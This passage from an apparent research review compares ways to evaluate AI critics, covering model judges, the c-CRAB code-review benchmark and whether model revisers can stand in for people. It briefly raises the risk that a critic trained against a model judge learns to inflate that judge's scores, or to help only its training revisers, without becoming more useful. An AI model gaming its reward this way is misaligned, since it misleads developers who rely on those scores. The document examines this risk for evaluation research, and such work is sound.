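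The critic trained for Qwen3-8B beat the much larger untrained critic, but the two trained for other models did worse than the untrained one. A developer who tested a critic only with the reviser it was trained with would overestimate how useful it is to other revisers.

### When the judge is also a model

Both the training reward and the analysis of critic and reviser size rely on model judges. gpt-oss-120B rated critique quality and adherence, assigned the TAIScores and selected the revisions used to train the writer. A critic trained against a judge may learn to raise that judge's scores without becoming more useful.

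As a check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks, with the same instructions. When both judges had a preference between two critiques, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their top choices overlapped for 89.5% of tasks, though counting ties for first place inflates that figure. The critiques seem to have come from Qwen3-8B before any critic training. If so, the check doesn't show whether the trained critic had learned to exploit gpt-oss-120B's tendencies.

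They also asked three students to compare finished texts for 50 writing tasks. The majority preferred the text by the writer trained with the TAIScore critic in 35 tasks, and the text by the writer trained with the 120B critic in 7. This supports the model judges' judgments of the writing. However, the students didn't see any critiques or revise anything.

Checking only a judge's final verdict can hide bad critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models that compare two answers, write a critique of both and choose the better one. Such a model can choose correctly for the wrong reasons. They therefore added a reward for covering the points that people's critiques would raise. When they removed this reward from one of their models, its accuracy on a test set fell only from 77.7% to 76.7%. But among its correct choices, the share with an unreliable critique rose from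 17% to 26%. (A critique counted as unreliable if GPT-5.5 found that its main arguments had little in common with those in a human critique.)

Li and colleagues then tested the critiques by having two models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, use them to revise answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and open-ended questions. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger gains than critiques from the training methods they compared it with. The design is stronger because the revisers come from different companies and the mathematics and programming answers can be checked without asking a model's opinion. However, the reported gains are raw, so they probably overstate every critic's usefulness.

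### Tests in place of a judge

For code, tests can replace the judge. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built the c-CRAB benchmark from 1,313 comments that people had made on pull requests. GPT-5.2 removed comments that didn't describe a checkable problem and tried to write a test for each of the remaining 595. The researchers kept 481 tests that failed on the code under review and passed on the later, corrected version. The coding agent Claude Code then tried to fix each problem using only the human comment, and the researchers kept the 234 tests that its fixes passed.

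One method scores an AI reviewer by giving its comments to the same coding agent and counting how many of the 234 tests pass after the agent revises the code. The wording of the comments doesn't matter. In one example, a human reviewer warned that a function would crash on the input [1]. Codex described the same fault in such different words that a standard measure of shared wording scored the match zero. The agent still used Codex's comment to fix the fault, and the test passed.

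The last two columns below are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Reviewer | Comments | Tests passed | Number of tests | Tests passed per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 75 | 5.6 |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% | 58 | 4.3 |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 54 | 10.3 |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 47 | 14.5 |

Codex comes last by tests passed but first by tests passed per comment. Reading seven comments per pull request to find one that matters is no burden to a coding agent, so the pass rate favours reviewers that comment a lot. To spare developers that burden, OpenAI accepted missing some problems in return for fewer false alarms.

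Zhang and colleagues report a 100% pass rate for human reviewers and describe a clear gap between people and AI tools, but the 100% is a result of how they selected the tests. The last selection step removed 247 of the 481 tests because the agent couldn't pass them with the human comment. On all 481, the human comments would have scored 49%. An AI reviewer's comments might have helped the agent pass some of the removed tests.

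The AI tools' rates have the opposite problem, because the benchmark gives no credit for useful comments on issues the human reviewers didn't mention. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and considered 77 useful (84%). The sample is small, but it suggests that a low pass rate mostly means the tool raised different issues from the human reviewers.

About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it, and some of these accept only the fix that the human reviewer wanted. In one pull request, a field could hold at most 200 characters, and the human reviewer asked for an unlimited field type. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit or documenting it. The revision failed because the test checked for the unlimited type. Failing it is defensible here, since a higher limit only postpones the problem, but in other cases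 such a test could reject a good alternative. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent tie at 38.1%.

Each test fails on the original code, so the pass rate is a raw gain from zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tests the agent would pass if asked to improve the code without a review. The 234 tests also don't check whether the agent broke something else by following a wrong comment. Running each project's existing tests after the revision would catch some of that damage.

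### Would people rank the critics in the same order?

Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues all used models as revisers, so their tests can't show whether people would rank the same critics in the same order. Saunders and colleagues came closest to making this comparison, because they tested model-written critiques both with models revising summaries and with people looking for flaws. But the people and models did different tasks, and the experiments didn't rank the same set of critics with both.

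Critics may rank differently with a model reviser than with a student, partly because a strong model may fix the draft without help. If it corrects nine of ten faults by itself, two critics can differ only in how much they help with the tenth. A student who would have noticed three of the faults could gain much more from the critic that explains the other seven well. A weaker model may be a better stand-in for that student, but only if it overlooks the same faults. Language models rarely make the spelling and grammar mistakes common in students' drafts, so even a weak one may need no help with problems that students find hard.

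Models and people also treat wrong advice differently. When Qwen3-8B received comments about a different draft, its revisions scored 0.42 points lower than those it made with no feedback. A person would probably notice that the comments didn't match the draft and ignore them. But people follow bad advice too, and Wu and Schunn's high-school students implemented about half of the low-quality comments they received. Models also sometimes resist wrong advice. Tanveer's solver kept most of the correct answers that its reviewer wrongly rejected.

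A model reviser's instructions also affect this. Kim and colleagues told theirs to use the critique as guidance while staying faithful to the task. A prompt to carry out every comment would probably raise adherence and increase the damage from wrong comments. A critic that is often wrong would then rank lower, even though its critiques hadn't changed.

People also know things about their work that a model reviser doesn't. Developers rejected many of CodeRabbit's valid comments because they had chosen the design deliberately. A model that sees only the code and the comment has no reason to reject it. Hedging a criticism made students less likely to act on it, but a model may not respond to tone in the same way. Models also don't get tired or run short of time, so they can't show whether people would still act on an important comment that comes ninth in a list of ten.

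More drafts from the same model don't solve this, because one model is still a sample of one reviser. Using several models of different sizes and from different developers would help. In the size comparisons by Kim and colleagues, the larger critic led to a higher gain with all five revisers, which ranged from 3B to 32B parameters. That ranking seems more likely to hold for people than the advantage of the critic trained for Qwen3-8B, which depended on matching the critic to the reviser.

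Someone could test the substitute directly by having people and several models revise the same drafts with critiques from the same five critics, then comparing the resulting rankings of the critics. With two critics, the rankings would match by chance half the time, but with five they would match only 1 time in 120. With 392 human revisions per critic, enough to detect a difference of d = 0.2 between any two, the human part would cost about $65,300. Including a deliberately bad critic, such as one that comments on the wrong draft, would be sensible because a substitute that can't identify that critic isn't worth using.

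If the rankings matched, developers could test most new critics with models and use people only for occasional checks. They would need to repeat the comparison for any critic trained with those model revisers, because it might have learned to write comments that help only those revisers.
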